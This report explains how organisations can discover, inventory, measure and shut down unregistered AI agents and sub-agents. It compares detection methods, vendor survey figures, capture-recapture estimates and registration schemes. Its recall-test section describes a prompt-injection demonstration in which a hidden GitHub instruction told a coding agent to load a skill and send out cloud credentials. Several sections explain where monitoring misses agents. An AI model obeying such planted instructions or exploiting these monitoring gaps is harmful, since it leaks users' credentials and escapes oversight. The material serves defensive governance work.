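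In October 2022 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 23-01, which made regular searches compulsory for US federal civilian agencies. It did so partly because the SolarWinds intrusions had shown it how little it could see of federal networks. Agencies had to run automated asset discovery every seven days from April 3, 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Tells Federal Agencies to Improve Asset Visibility, Vulnerability Detection*. They could scan the network, monitor traffic passively, search logs or query the software that manages their cloud systems. They also had to start a vulnerability scan every 14 days, even if the previous one was still running.

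The directive covers devices with network addresses. CISA says it does not address software management, and it excludes cloud software that a third party manages. An agency could therefore comply fully and find every laptop without learning that one of them runs an agent. A vulnerability scan with enough access may list a laptop's applications, which might reveal an installed agent but probably not a home-made script. The seven-day interval also suits laptops, which last for years, better than agents that run for minutes.

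### Traffic to model providers

An agent that uses a rented model has to connect to it over a network. DNS logs, or the logs of a web proxy (a server that passes on staff's internet traffic), can show a computer connecting to an AI developer's programming interface, which usually has a different address from the developer's chatbot. Checking these logs works well for a first survey because nothing has to be installed on each machine. Connections from an accounts server at three in the morning are particularly informative because they are unlikely to come from a person using a chatbot.

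The log identifies the computer but not the program. If an approved application and an unapproved script on the same laptop call the same AI developer, their traffic looks alike. An agent can also reach its model through an aggregator, a company that resells many developers' models, or through a relay with a harmless-looking name. A laptop at home may bypass the company network, and a model running on the laptop itself produces no outside traffic. Most false alarms come from chatbots and approved software.

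Researchers can learn more from encrypted traffic by studying the size and timing of its packets. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) used this method to identify which agent a person was using. It reports a score of 0.82, on a scale where 1 means no missed or mistaken identifications, and 0.81 when the test included unfamiliar agents. The method often mistook one general-purpose text agent for another. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) applies the method to 2,838 runs of cooperating agents to try to infer their task. It also cites research on website traffic in which laboratory results did not necessarily hold on real networks. Both papers treat the technique as a threat to privacy, and an employer that used it on staff would be exploiting the same weakness.

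### Programs running on laptops and servers

Monitoring software on a computer can list the running programs, who started each one, and what connections each has open. Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint uses this method to find agents on Windows machines, and Microsoft's list of supported products includes Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenClaw. Defender creates one entry for each combination of user, device and type of agent, so if one user runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on the same device, it appears once. According to Microsoft, the entry can include the agent's version, its MCP servers and whether it approves its own actions automatically. In June 2026 the feature was still in preview and required one of the more expensive licences, Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported.

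A product list produces few false alarms, but it cannot find an agent that somebody wrote in an afternoon. Such an agent appears in the list of running programs only as Python or whichever general-purpose program runs the script. Searching instead for behaviour, such as a script that holds an encrypted connection and starts a shell, would also flag ordinary developer tools. For example, the command that installs a JavaScript package downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs installation scripts in a shell.

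Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioural twins if they do the same things and differ only in their identity or that of the service they contact. For example, one script might query an AI model for instructions every five seconds while another queries a package library for updates, and both send commands to a shell. A detector that looks only at the pattern of programs and connections must flag both or neither. Canale and Soulis therefore built a detector that first checks whether a program contacts a known AI service and then whether it runs commands. They concede that a richer behavioural test, using the timing of a model's replies, might also separate the twins.

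Periodic checks miss agents that start and stop between them. Windows can instead record every program start, connection and DNS request as it happens, and a company could search these records for programs that look up an AI developer's address and then open a shell. This would catch short runs, but the company would have to store and search much more data. The search is easier on servers, where fewer programs need to contact an AI model, but a monitor on the host can still miss agents inside virtual machines.

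This method intrudes on staff even if the software reads no messages, because hourly records of a named person's active tools form a timeline of that person's work. European data protection law requires an impact assessment when such processing is likely to create a high risk for employees. French companies with at least 50 employees must also inform and consult their works council before introducing the monitoring. Microsoft's scans run without notifying users, according to its deployment guidance. Canale and Soulis's tool instead shows users a notice that they must acknowledge.

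### Permissions granted through OAuth

OAuth is a standard that lets people give an application access to their account on another service without sharing their password. Suppose a buyer at the furniture maker signs up for an online agent that sorts email. The agent's website sends her to the company's mail service, where she can allow the agent to read her messages. If she does, the service issues the agent a token, a digital key that works only for the permissions she approved. The agent may be able to renew the token for months, even if she never opens its website again.

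When someone grants an application access to email, the mail service records the application's name, the person who approved it and the permissions. IT Tech Ninjas' *The 2026 guide to uncovering unsanctioned cloud apps* puts these grants first among the records a company should check. They are especially useful for finding agents that run entirely on someone else's servers and leave no program on a laptop. They also show what an agent can access, which its inventory entry needs to include.

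The list omits agents that use a password, a separate key or the employee's open browser session. It also does not show which applications contain an agent. Most listed applications are ordinary software, but a meeting scheduler that staff approved three years ago may have had an agent added last month. The privacy risk is fairly low because the list contains no messages, although an application's name can be revealing if, for example, somebody has linked a therapist's booking service to a work calendar.

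### Cloud audit logs and agent-building platforms

Cloud companies can log the calls that customers' accounts make to their services. If somebody runs an agent on the furniture maker's cloud account and uses a model hosted there, the log can show which identity called the model and which data that identity read. It can also record any accounts, keys and scheduled jobs the agent creates, which may outlast the agent. Customers often have to switch on the most detailed logs and pay to store them.

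These logs contain little information about an agent that runs elsewhere and never connects to the company's cloud. If an agent uses an employee's login, its actions look like the employee's. A script that only sends text to a model for summarising will cause a false alarm. Logs of software accounts raise few privacy concerns, but logs of employees' accounts raise more because they also record the employees' ordinary work.

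Administrators can find unregistered agents much more directly on an agent-building platform's admin page, because the platform has to keep a list of the agents it hosts. The list can include agents that an employee built there and never entered in the company's inventory. Microsoft lists agents from its own platforms, supported outside clouds and employees' devices on one page. Such a list produces few false alarms, apart from abandoned experiments, and intrudes little on staff. It still misses agents on unsupported platforms and any that an employee runs through a personal subscription.

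### Code, stored keys and gateway logs

Agents that employees build themselves usually need a software library for calling a model and an API key that charges the calls to an account. A company can search its code repositories for both, along with the text files that define sub-agents, skills and MCP servers. This search can find an agent before it first runs, and the repository normally shows who wrote it. If the key belongs to the company's account, the AI developer's usage records may also show whether anything still uses it.

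Searches miss anything outside the places they check. For example, Canale and Soulis's detector reads settings files in the user's main folders but not in individual projects, so it misses MCP servers that an employee has set up for one project. Tutorials, test code and abandoned experiments also cause false alarms. Searching everything on an employee's laptop is more intrusive than searching a shared repository because it could expose personal files.

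A gateway can log the time, API key and model for each call to a model or tool. If it also keeps the content, staff can tell an agent from a chatbot, because an agent's requests carry the results of its tool calls back to the model. The log misses any calls that don't pass through the gateway, and several agents that share a key will look like one. Keeping the full content exposes employees' prompts, so a company that only wants to find agents could store just the model, key and tool names. A gateway can also enforce registration by refusing calls from unregistered agents.

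| Method | Signal | Identifies well | Misses | False alarms | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic to model providers | Connections to AI developers' addresses | Computers that use rented models | The program responsible; relays; local models; laptops off the network | Chatbots and approved software | Moderate; high if packet patterns reveal topics |
| Process monitoring | Running programs, their connections and commands | Known products; some home-made agents | Short runs; virtual machines; agents hosted elsewhere | Few from product lists, many from behaviour alone | High, because it builds a timeline of each person's use |
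| OAuth grants | Permissions that staff gave to applications | Hosted agents and what they can reach | Agents using passwords, keys or an open browser session | Ordinary applications | Fairly low |
| Cloud audit logs | Calls to the company's cloud services | Agents in the company's own cloud | Agents elsewhere; agents on borrowed logins | Programs that call a model but are not agents | Low for software accounts, higher for staff |
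| Platform administrators' pages | The platform's list of its agents | Agents built there, often with their creators | Agents on other platforms or personal subscriptions | Few, mostly abandoned experiments | Low |
| Code and key scans | Model libraries, keys and settings files | Home-made agents and their authors | Code outside the searched places | Tutorials, tests and dead code | Low in shared repositories, high on laptops |
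| Gateway logs | Calls to models and tools | Agents that use the gateway | Anything that bypasses it | Few if the log shows tool calls | High if the log keeps prompts |

### One laptop, four things to find

Suppose an engineer at the furniture maker installs Claude Code on a company laptop and pays for it with a personal subscription. The engineer asks it to sort a folder of old invoices by supplier, a job that takes four minutes. Claude Code starts a sub-agent, which writes a Python script and saves it in the engineer's documents folder. To keep the supplier data off the internet, the sub-agent runs the script with an open-weight model on the same laptop through Ollama, a program for running such models.

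| Method | Coding agent | Sub-agent | Script | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic to model providers | Yes, as a laptop contacting Anthropic | No, its traffic looks like the parent's | No | Only the original download |
| Process monitoring | Yes | Only the commands it runs | As a Python process, while it runs | Yes, as the Ollama program |
| OAuth grants | Only if the engineer linked it to a company account | No | No | No |
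| Cloud audit logs | No | No | No | No |
| Platform administrators' pages | No, the subscription is personal | No | No | No |
| Code and key scans | Its settings, if in a searched folder | Only if it has a saved definition in a searched folder | If in a searched folder | Its local address, if the script contains it |
| Gateway logs | No | No | No | No |

Process monitoring works best here, but it can still miss agents. Microsoft's product list includes Claude Code and the desktop version of Ollama, so the company could find both, but the list would not include the script. Canale and Soulis's detector also checks for programs connected to the network ports that local models normally use, so it could detect the script if a scan ran during those four minutes. An hourly scan at a random moment has a 1 in 15 chance of falling within them.

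No method in the table identifies the sub-agent separately, because it ran inside Claude Code's own process. Claude Code keeps the sub-agent's transcript on the laptop for 30 days by default, but anyone who reads it also reads the engineer's work. The sub-agent is too short-lived to need an inventory entry, but the script needs one because it will still be there next year and colleagues may come to depend on it.

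Small changes to the case would alter the table. If the engineer used a company subscription, the AI developer's administrator page might show the usage. If the script read invoices from the company's cloud storage, the audit log could record the reads under the engineer's name. If everything ran inside WSL 2, which lets Windows users run Linux in a virtual machine, ordinary process monitoring could miss all four parts. When Canale and Soulis tested an agent in WSL 2, their detector and the three simpler ones they compared it with all missed the agent.

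### How accurate is detection?

There appears to be no independent test of how well these methods find unregistered agents. Microsoft's documentation lists the products that its local discovery feature looks for but gives no detection or false-alarm rate. Canale and Soulis published detailed measurements, but they tested their own open-source tool on the first author's laptop.

The test used 12 small synthetic agents and nine ordinary workloads, three of which behaved like the agents. Most of the agents kept a connection to a real AI service open, using an invalid key, and sent harmless commands to a shell. The whole test was repeated five times with standard user rights.

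| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Ordinary workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| List of product names | 0 | 0 |
| Script with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Canale and Soulis's detector | 12 | 0 |

The counts show what each detector did in most of the five runs. The product list could only score zero because none of the synthetic agents was a product. The two behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the package installation, as expected from the argument about twins.

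Canale and Soulis themselves caution that the perfect score in the last row is less impressive than it looks. They had corrected the detector after earlier versions failed on some of the same cases. The detector found two of the 12 agents in only three runs out of five. Nine workloads are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if they had been a random sample of office software, zero false alarms out of nine would be compatible with a true rate as high as 34%.

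The timing of the scans inflated the detector's results more than anything else, because each scan ran within seconds of the agent starting. For many AI services, the detector can recognise a connection only while Windows stores the name it looked up, which is five minutes at most. Canale and Soulis kept agents connected to four such services for six minutes, and after 295 seconds the detector could not recognise any of the connections. An hourly scan would usually miss such an agent. Anthropic publishes a range of addresses used only for its programming interface, so the detector can still recognise connections to its models after the name is gone. But an agent that contacted Anthropic every ten seconds and disconnected in between appeared in only 15 of 40 scans run at random intervals.

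More frequent scans would catch more short runs. Each scan used about 0.4 seconds of processor time, so scanning every five minutes would use about two minutes of a laptop's processor time a day. It would also make the timeline of each employee's work twelve times as detailed as hourly scans do. Varying the scan times would take no extra processing and could catch a short job that always runs at ten past nine, which scans on the hour would always miss.

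A detector with a low error rate can still waste a lot of time when few laptops run unregistered agents. Suppose the furniture maker has 500 laptops and 10 of them run one. A detector that finds 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 490 will produce about 18 alerts, more than half of them false. Somebody has to investigate each alert, and every false one means questioning an employee who did nothing wrong.

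### Do bans push agents out of sight?

An organisation could try to avoid much of this searching by forbidding unapproved agents and blocking the ones it knows about. Microsoft (2026) lets administrators block common methods of running OpenClaw on company devices. Critics say a ban mostly moves agents to places where the company cannot find them. A coding agent on a company laptop leaves traces: a running program, a settings folder and network connections. If an employee copies company files to a home computer and runs the agent there, the company cannot see those traces, and its data is on a machine it does not manage.

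The NCSC's September 2026 advice says that simply banning AI tools is unlikely to work, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’*. If policies do not meet business needs, the agency expects staff to keep adopting new services before anyone can assess them, ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* reports. Its older guidance on shadow IT says that punishing one employee makes colleagues less willing to admit what they use. Goyal (2026) argues in *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure* that bans increase the risk.

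The evidence that bans lead employees to hide their AI use is weaker than the agreement on this point suggests. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which prohibition left almost as much risk as the baseline, but that result depends on the model's assumptions about how employees behave. They also cite a 2025 survey in which 61% of employees had avoided revealing that they used AI. The survey figure covers employees in general, so it does not show that bans caused the secrecy.

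The same critics describe most users of unapproved tools as well-meaning people who may not know that a policy exists, which is in tension with their argument that bans lead to concealment. Many such people would presumably obey a clear rule once they heard of it, particularly if the company offered an approved agent that did the same job. The ban would then leave fewer agents to search for, even if a determined minority moved to their own computers. For some agents, such as one that can release payments without a clerk, a company may reasonably insist on a ban even if it leads some people to hide their use.

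A company cannot tell from its own logs whether staff have stopped using agents after a ban. If traffic to AI developers' services falls by 80%, staff may have stopped using agents or may have switched to using them on their phones. Anonymous surveys before and after the ban would be better evidence, though some people would still not answer honestly.

The furniture maker can reduce the risk by controlling access to data as well as software. If only company-managed laptops can open the supplier database, an agent on an engineer's home computer cannot log in to it, even if nobody knows the agent exists. The engineer could still take the data home in a file, so the company would also need to provide approved agents quickly enough that people who want one are willing to wait.

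## How complete are agent inventories, and how can anyone tell?

Nobody can count the agents they haven't found, so any estimate of how complete an inventory is depends partly on guesswork. Most published figures come from companies that sell software for finding or controlling agents, or from surveys those companies paid for, and the figures measure different things.

### 18,000 agents and 300 approvals

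CrowdStrike makes security software that runs on its customers' computers. In August 2026 an unnamed Fortune 500 customer switched on CrowdStrike's agent discovery feature and found 18,000 AI agents. The company had approved 300. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reported that the agents included the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Kiro. CrowdStrike would not say how many of the other 17,700 were unsanctioned.

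One approval may cover a whole product. If the company had approved Claude Code once and 6,000 engineers had installed it, that approval would cover a third of the 18,000 agents on its computers. If each approval covered only one agent, the company had approved at most 1.7% of them.

It is also unclear what the 18,000 includes. Columbus describes the agents as active, but CrowdStrike (2026) says its inventory lists "every running and dormant agent", so the total may include coding agents that someone tried once and never used again. The total probably excludes agents in the customer's cloud systems, because CrowdStrike lists discovery there as "coming soon".

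CrowdStrike has also told investors that companies have roughly 90 agents per employee, citing outside research that it did not identify. At that ratio, a company with 18,000 agents would have 200 employees, far fewer than a Fortune 500 company normally has. Either the two figures count different things or the search missed nearly all the agents. CrowdStrike's own totals also vary widely with the unit. In March 2026 it counted about 1,800 distinct AI applications and nearly 160 million instances of them.

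### Reco's figures on AI tools

Reco, which sells software for overseeing workplace applications, reported in August 2026 that four in five AI tools ran without IT oversight. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds*, Reco's product collected the data at 62 large enterprises, and "oversight" means approval by IT or security staff. SC Media notes that the tools include browser extensions and MCP servers, so many of them are not agents.

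Unapproved tools' share of all tools can also differ greatly from their share of use. If a company has five approved tools with 1,000 users each and 20 unapproved tools with one user each, unapproved tools make up 80% of its tools but have less than 1% of the users.

Reco's *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026) gives a separate figure of 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees for small and medium-sized companies. One person may have several, so this does not mean that 41% of employees use one. The same companies had authorised 79% of their online software, so even a company that manages ordinary software well can lose track of AI tools.

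### The Cloud Security Alliance surveys

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes cloud security, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the past year, 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. The press release's headline says that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, which is a different claim because the discovered agents are no longer unknown. Some of the other 18% may have found none because they hardly looked.

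In the same survey, 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their view of their agents, and 82% had found unknown agents within the year, so at least half must have done both. Some may have become confident because they found those agents, but an IT department's confidence is still poor evidence that its inventory is complete.

An earlier survey, reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), asked 285 professionals in September and October 2025 about their organisations' inventories of agents. Of these, 21% said their organisation kept a real-time registry or inventory, 32% had records that were not real-time, 32% planned to build a registry within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. Even if all the unsure respondents had a real-time registry, the share would be only 30%. It may have risen since then if the organisations with plans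 carried them out.

Many of these organisations also keep more than one list. 60% said they maintain a registry in a custom or standalone database, 42% in the system that manages logins, 34% in an internal service registry and 17% on an outside agent platform. These shares add up to 153% because some organisations named more than one place. Some agents are therefore probably on two lists and others on none.

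The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports a third survey, of 445 professionals, conducted in September and November 2025. In it, 54% reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. That range is too wide to give much idea of scale, and respondents could only report agents they knew about or suspected.

| Source | What it counts | Method | Commercial interest | Result |
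|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, reported by Columbus | Agents on one company's computers | Software on each computer | CrowdStrike sells the software | 18,000 found, 300 approved |
| Reco | AI tools at 62 large enterprises | Data from Reco's product | Reco sells the product | 80% without IT or security approval |
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | Online survey | Token Security paid | 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year |
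| Cloud Security Alliance, September and October 2025 | 285 IT and security professionals | Online survey | Strata Identity paid | 21% had a real-time inventory |
| Cloud Security Alliance, September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | Online survey | Zenity paid | 54% reported 1 to 100 unsanctioned agents |

Reco's 80% is a share of tools, while the 82% in the January survey is a share of respondents, so the two figures don't confirm each other. A respondent whose company found one unknown agent among 1,000 would count towards the 82% as much as a respondent whose company found 17,700. The figures can't be averaged or used to show a trend, and none of them gives the coverage of a typical inventory.

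The companies that paid for the surveys sell agent security products and helped write the questions, although the Cloud Security Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. CrowdStrike presumably chose its most dramatic customer case for a keynote. These are good reasons to distrust the exact numbers. But the figures all suggest that organisations that search for agents usually find some they didn't know about, and the CrowdStrike case shows that the number found can be 60 times the number approved. An organisation that has never searched should therefore assume that its inventory is incomplete.

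### How often a scan catches a short-lived agent

Part of the gap comes from agents that start and stop between scans. If an agent runs for L minutes and scans happen every T minutes, the chance that a scan catches it is L/T, or 100% if L is at least T. This holds if the agent starts at a random time and each scan is instantaneous and detects every agent running at that moment.

| Agent's lifetime | Weekly scans | Daily scans | Hourly scans |
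|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 0.04% | 0.3% | 7% |
| 1 hour | 0.6% | 4% | 100% |
| 8 hours | 5% | 33% | 100% |
| 3 days | 43% | 100% | 100% |

If a company's agents start 12,000 sub-agents a day and each runs for four minutes, hourly scans would catch about 800 of them. The company would have to scan at least every four minutes to catch them all.

Scans are more likely to catch an agent that runs repeatedly. Suppose an employee's script runs an agent for four minutes once a day, at varying times. Over 30 days, daily scans have an 8% chance of catching at least one run, while hourly scans have an 87% chance. Hourly scans can therefore find most short recurring jobs, which are also the ones most likely to need an inventory entry.

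Scans also overrepresent long-running agents. Suppose a company starts 100 agents a day that run for four minutes and 100 that run for eight hours. A scan at a random moment would find about 33 of the long-running agents and usually none of the short ones. Someone relying on the scans would conclude that nearly all the company's agents run for hours, when half finish in minutes.

Event logs avoid this problem because they don't depend on when anyone looks. CrowdStrike (2026) describes its discovery of agents as continuous, but it can trace tool calls only for supported agents. For sub-agents that run inside a parent's process, the company still needs the harness's log.

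A company needs both logs and a search of installed software, saved agent definitions and scheduled jobs, because logs can miss agents that rarely run. The search could find those agents while they are dormant.

### Estimating how many agents remain unseen

A company can compare two searches to estimate how many agents it has missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. For example, they mark and release some fish, then check what share of a later catch is marked. Statisticians also use it to estimate how many people are missing from official records. *Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap* (Sangnawakij, Lerdsuwansri and colleagues, 2026) applies it to suicides in Cambodia and heroin use in Thailand.

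Suppose one method, such as monitoring the programs on each laptop, finds 400 agents. A second, such as searching network logs, finds 300, and 200 agents appear in both. The first method found 200 of the second method's 300 agents, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all agents, then 400 is two-thirds of the total, which is 600.

The formula is N = A × B / M, where A and B are the numbers of agents each method found, M is the number both found, and N is the estimated total. Here that gives 400 × 300 / 200 = 600.

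| | Second method found it | Second method missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method found it | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| First method missed it | 100 | 100 (estimate) | 200 |
| Total | 300 | 300 | 600 |

The company knows of 500 agents (400 + 300 − 200), so it has probably missed about 100. A standard formula that accounts only for chance gives a 95% range of roughly 566 to 633 for the total, which would mean the company has missed between about 66 and 133.

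Small organisations will get much less from the calculation. If the furniture maker's two methods found 12 and 9 agents, with 3 in both, the estimate would be 36. With 2 in both, it would be 54, and with 4 it would be 27. The furniture maker would do better to spend the time investigating the 18 agents it had found.

The inventory can serve as one of the two lists. If an independent search finds 400 agents and 200 of them are in the inventory, the inventory's estimated coverage is 50%. This estimate holds only if agents in the inventory are no easier to find than the rest. They are often easier to find, because approved agents tend to run on company machines under recognisable names. The true coverage would then be below 50%.

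### When the estimate is too low

The calculation assumes the two methods are independent, meaning that an agent found by one is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Methods for finding agents often break this assumption. A well-known coding agent on a company laptop is easy to find in both program lists and network logs, while a home-made script may be missed in both.

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, of which 300 are well-known products and 700 are home-made. Each method finds 90% of the products and 10% of the home-made agents.

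| | Products | Home-made agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| First method found | 270 | 70 | 340 |
| Second method found | 270 | 70 | 340 |
| Both found | 243 | 7 | 250 |
| Estimated total | 300 | 700 | 462 |

Using the last column alone, the company would estimate a total of 340 × 340 / 250, or about 462 agents. It already knows of 430, so it would conclude it had missed about 32, when it had actually missed 570. The two methods find so many of the same agents because both find the easy ones, which makes each method look far more thorough than it is.

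Calculating the estimate separately for products and home-made agents solves the problem in this example because, within each group, each method is equally likely to find any agent. But the estimate of 700 home-made agents depends on the seven that both methods found. If they had found five in common, the estimate would have been 980. Real companies will also have more than two kinds of agent, and may not know how to sort them.

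With results from three or more methods, statisticians can account for some of the dependence between methods, as the National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* explains. A company without a statistician can calculate a separate estimate from each pair of methods and compare them. If two pairs give about 600 and the third gives 900, the methods in at least one pair are not independent.

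These corrections cannot account for agents that no method could have found. If 200 more agents run on employees' home computers, where neither method can detect them, the first example still gives 600 when the true total is 800. The company should therefore report "about 600 agents on our own computers and network" and list the places it did not search.

### When the estimate is too high

Two methods that search different places will find few of the same agents, which makes the estimate too high. For example, program monitoring on laptops and an agent-building platform's admin page may have no agents in common, and then the formula divides by zero. The company should add such results together instead of using them for an estimate.

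Poor matching has a similar effect. One method might identify an agent by its laptop and the other by the account it uses. If staff in the first example failed to match 20 of the 200 agents found by both methods, the estimate would rise from 600 to 667. False alarms also inflate the estimate, since ordinary software that one method mistakes for an agent is unlikely to appear in the other method's results. If 50 of the first method's 400 agents were false alarms, the correct estimate would be 525.

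The two searches should also cover the same period. If one takes place in January and the other in June, some agents will have ended and others will have started in between, which reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

A company can check its methods more directly by planting test agents. Somebody outside the security team could set up 20 harmless agents of different kinds, including home-made scripts and short scheduled jobs, and see how many the searches find. If the searches find 14, their detection rate is 70%, although with only 20 test agents the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. Knowing which kinds of agent the searches missed would be more useful than the percentage. The result applies to the company's real agents only if the test agents resemble them.

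### Timing how fast a company can list and stop agents

An inventory that covers 95% of agents may still be no help in an emergency if nobody can search it by tool, or if the missing 5% includes the agents that can release payments. A company can test its inventory by picking a tool or model and timing how long it takes to list and stop every agent that uses it. Manufacturers rehearse product recalls in a similar way.

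CrowdStrike demonstrated the first half of such a test at its September 2026 conference. In the demonstration, an engineer's Claude Code agent followed a link to a discussion page on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The page contained a hidden instruction to load a skill and send out the engineer's cloud credentials. CrowdStrike's software blocked the attempt, and a query then found 12 agents that had used the same skill.

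An inventory should answer this kind of question quickly, but CrowdStrike prepared the demonstration itself, and the audience could not independently check whether the query had missed a thirteenth agent. The query also looked only for agents that had used the skill. A real search has to include agents that have the skill installed but haven't used it yet, because they could still use it later.

The furniture maker could run a test like this four times a year:

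1. Somebody outside the security team picks a tool, skill or model and announces it without warning.
2. The security team lists every agent that can use it or has used it in the past 90 days, with each agent's owner and location.
3. Somebody else checks the list against a record the team did not use, such as the tool's own access log.
4. The team stops the agents, or test copies of any that are doing urgent work.
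5. The tool's log is checked for further calls over the next 24 hours, in case a scheduled job restarts an agent.

Suppose the furniture maker picks its order lookup tool. The security team lists seven agents in 20 minutes, but the tool's log shows calls from nine, and the team doesn't find the other two until the next afternoon. The company should record the result as "seven of nine in 20 minutes, all nine in 28 hours". If it recorded only the first time, a team could score well by quickly producing an incomplete list.

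If the furniture maker always picks the tool for the test from its own inventory, it will never pick one that is missing from the inventory. Some tests should therefore start from another source, such as an AI developer's bill or a skill found in a code repository.

Sometimes a company can stop agents from using a tool without finding them first. If the furniture maker switches off the order lookup on its own server, all nine agents lose access, including the two the team missed. The company still needs the list to know which work has stopped and which agents may already have acted on bad data. A skill is harder to withdraw because it is a file that people and agents can copy, and no central switch disables every copy. For rented models, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced a product in November that it says gives quick control over access to AI models. Such a control could not stop an agent that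 runs its model on an employee's own laptop.

Stopping one agent can disrupt other agents and employees. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports on a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, which the security company Aembit paid for. To contain an agent, 49% disable its identity or revoke its access tokens, and 42% shut down the computing environment where it runs. But 43% use shared service accounts for agents, and 31% let agents work under employees' identities. Disabling a shared account stops every agent that uses it, and disabling an employee's account also locks out the employee. The test should record these side effects.

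### Are banks ready to shut AI systems down?

Banks have long kept inventories, so their ability to stop a faulty system is a useful guide to how other organisations might do. The most widely quoted figure, 72%, comes from an April 2026 survey of 230 US banking professionals. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* presents it as the share of banks without these controls. A kill switch is a way to shut a system down at once.

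In the survey for Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), respondents chose the area of AI incident response in which their institution was "least prepared". They were not asked whether it had a kill switch. Of the respondents, 34.35% chose kill-switch protocols and 37.83% chose reporting AI failures to regulators, and the 72% is the sum of the two. A respondent from a well-prepared bank still had to name its weakest area, while one from a bank with no kill switch might have chosen reporting, so the share of banks without a kill switch could be higher or lower than 34%. Wolters Kluwer (2026) makes the same mistake in its own press release, describing the 34.35% as saying that the protocols "aren't in place".

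The survey does show that many bankers consider shutting down AI a relative weakness. A survey of 950 business executives by Grant Thornton (2026), an accounting and advisory firm, is more directly relevant to the case for a timed test. It found that banks were the most likely of the industries surveyed to say their AI controls were untested. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a kill switch nobody has tested in production "isn't a control".

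How quickly a company needs to identify an agent depends on what the agent can do. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated a dormant program, which made millions of mistaken trades and lost $440 million in 45 minutes, or nearly $10 million a minute. Taking 20 minutes to identify that program would have been far too slow. Twenty minutes would probably be acceptable for the furniture maker's invoice agent, because it only drafts payments for a clerk to release.

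A sudden stop can also do harm. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the FDIC, warned in the same article that taking an AI system offline while it is processing payments, with nothing to replace it, is itself an incident. He recommends slowing the system, restricting it and adding human approval before stopping it completely. In the furniture maker's test, the team could first remove the invoice agent's ability to draft payments but let it keep reading invoices, then time how long a clerk takes to take over the remaining work.

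## Can registration be enforced when a sub-agent or tool is created?

Searches find an agent only after it has started, and often after it has finished. A company can instead require registration before granting access. An unregistered agent then gets no credential (a password, key or token that proves its identity to other systems), so it cannot log in to the mailbox, the order database or any other shared system that checks credentials. It might still exist, but it could do much less harm.

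The rule works well for agents that run separately and log in for themselves, but much less well for sub-agents inside a parent's process, which can already use the parent's credentials.

### From request to expiry

Suppose the invoice agent wants a sub-agent at 9:14 to read a 900-line invoice. With enforced registration, the following would happen:

1. The invoice agent asks an issuing service for a sub-agent, giving the task, tools, model and time needed.
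2. The service looks up the invoice agent's entry. It refuses if there is no entry or if the request goes beyond what the entry allows.
3. The service records the sub-agent's ID, its parent's ID, the person responsible and an expiry time.
4. The service issues a credential that works only for the order lookup, and only until 9:29.
5. The order database checks the credential on every call.
6. At 9:29 the credential stops working, and the service marks the record as closed.

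Most short-lived sub-agents don't need their own inventory entry, so the record can be a line in a log under the parent's entry. The company should keep the record after closing it, since an investigator may need the lineage months later.

The service should write the record before it issues the credential. If it crashes in between, the company has a record of a sub-agent that never ran, which is harmless. If it issued the credential first, a crash could leave a working credential with no record.

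*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that follows much of this procedure. L3M is a harness that keeps a ledger of which agents exist, which agent started each one, and what permissions each received. When a parent requests a sub-agent, L3M rereads the parent's permissions from the ledger and refuses any request that exceeds them, rather than trimming it to fit. Refusal exposes the mistake at once, whereas a sub-agent with trimmed permissions might start work and fail halfway. Each sub-agent's name also begins with its parent's, as in "alice/main/worker", so the name records the lineage.

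If every sub-agent's permissions fall within its parent's, no later generation can have permissions that the first agent lacks. Eisenach and colleagues proved a limit of this kind in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. They found that the simplest version was false, because in L3M a sub-agent also gets access to its parent's own working files, which the parent's stored permissions don't list. The limit they proved therefore adds those files at each generation. It doesn't cover permissions that a person grants later.

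Limiting each sub-agent separately does not limit their combined total. If the invoice agent may create 50 payment drafts a day and passes that permission to 20 sub-agents, they could create 1,000 a day. L3M avoids this for calls to AI models by making the parent lend part of its allowance. A parent with 100 calls left that lends 60 to one sub-agent cannot lend 50 to another. The furniture maker would need a similar shared count for emails and payment drafts.

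### Directories, registries and gateways

The directory that holds a company's staff accounts can also hold accounts for agents. In Microsoft Entra Agent ID, an administrator should be able to cut off one agent through its identity, or a group of agents through the blueprint that holds their credentials. Temporary identities there take an unpredictable time to create, so the directory is better suited to long-lived agents, whose sub-agents can use short-lived tokens instead.

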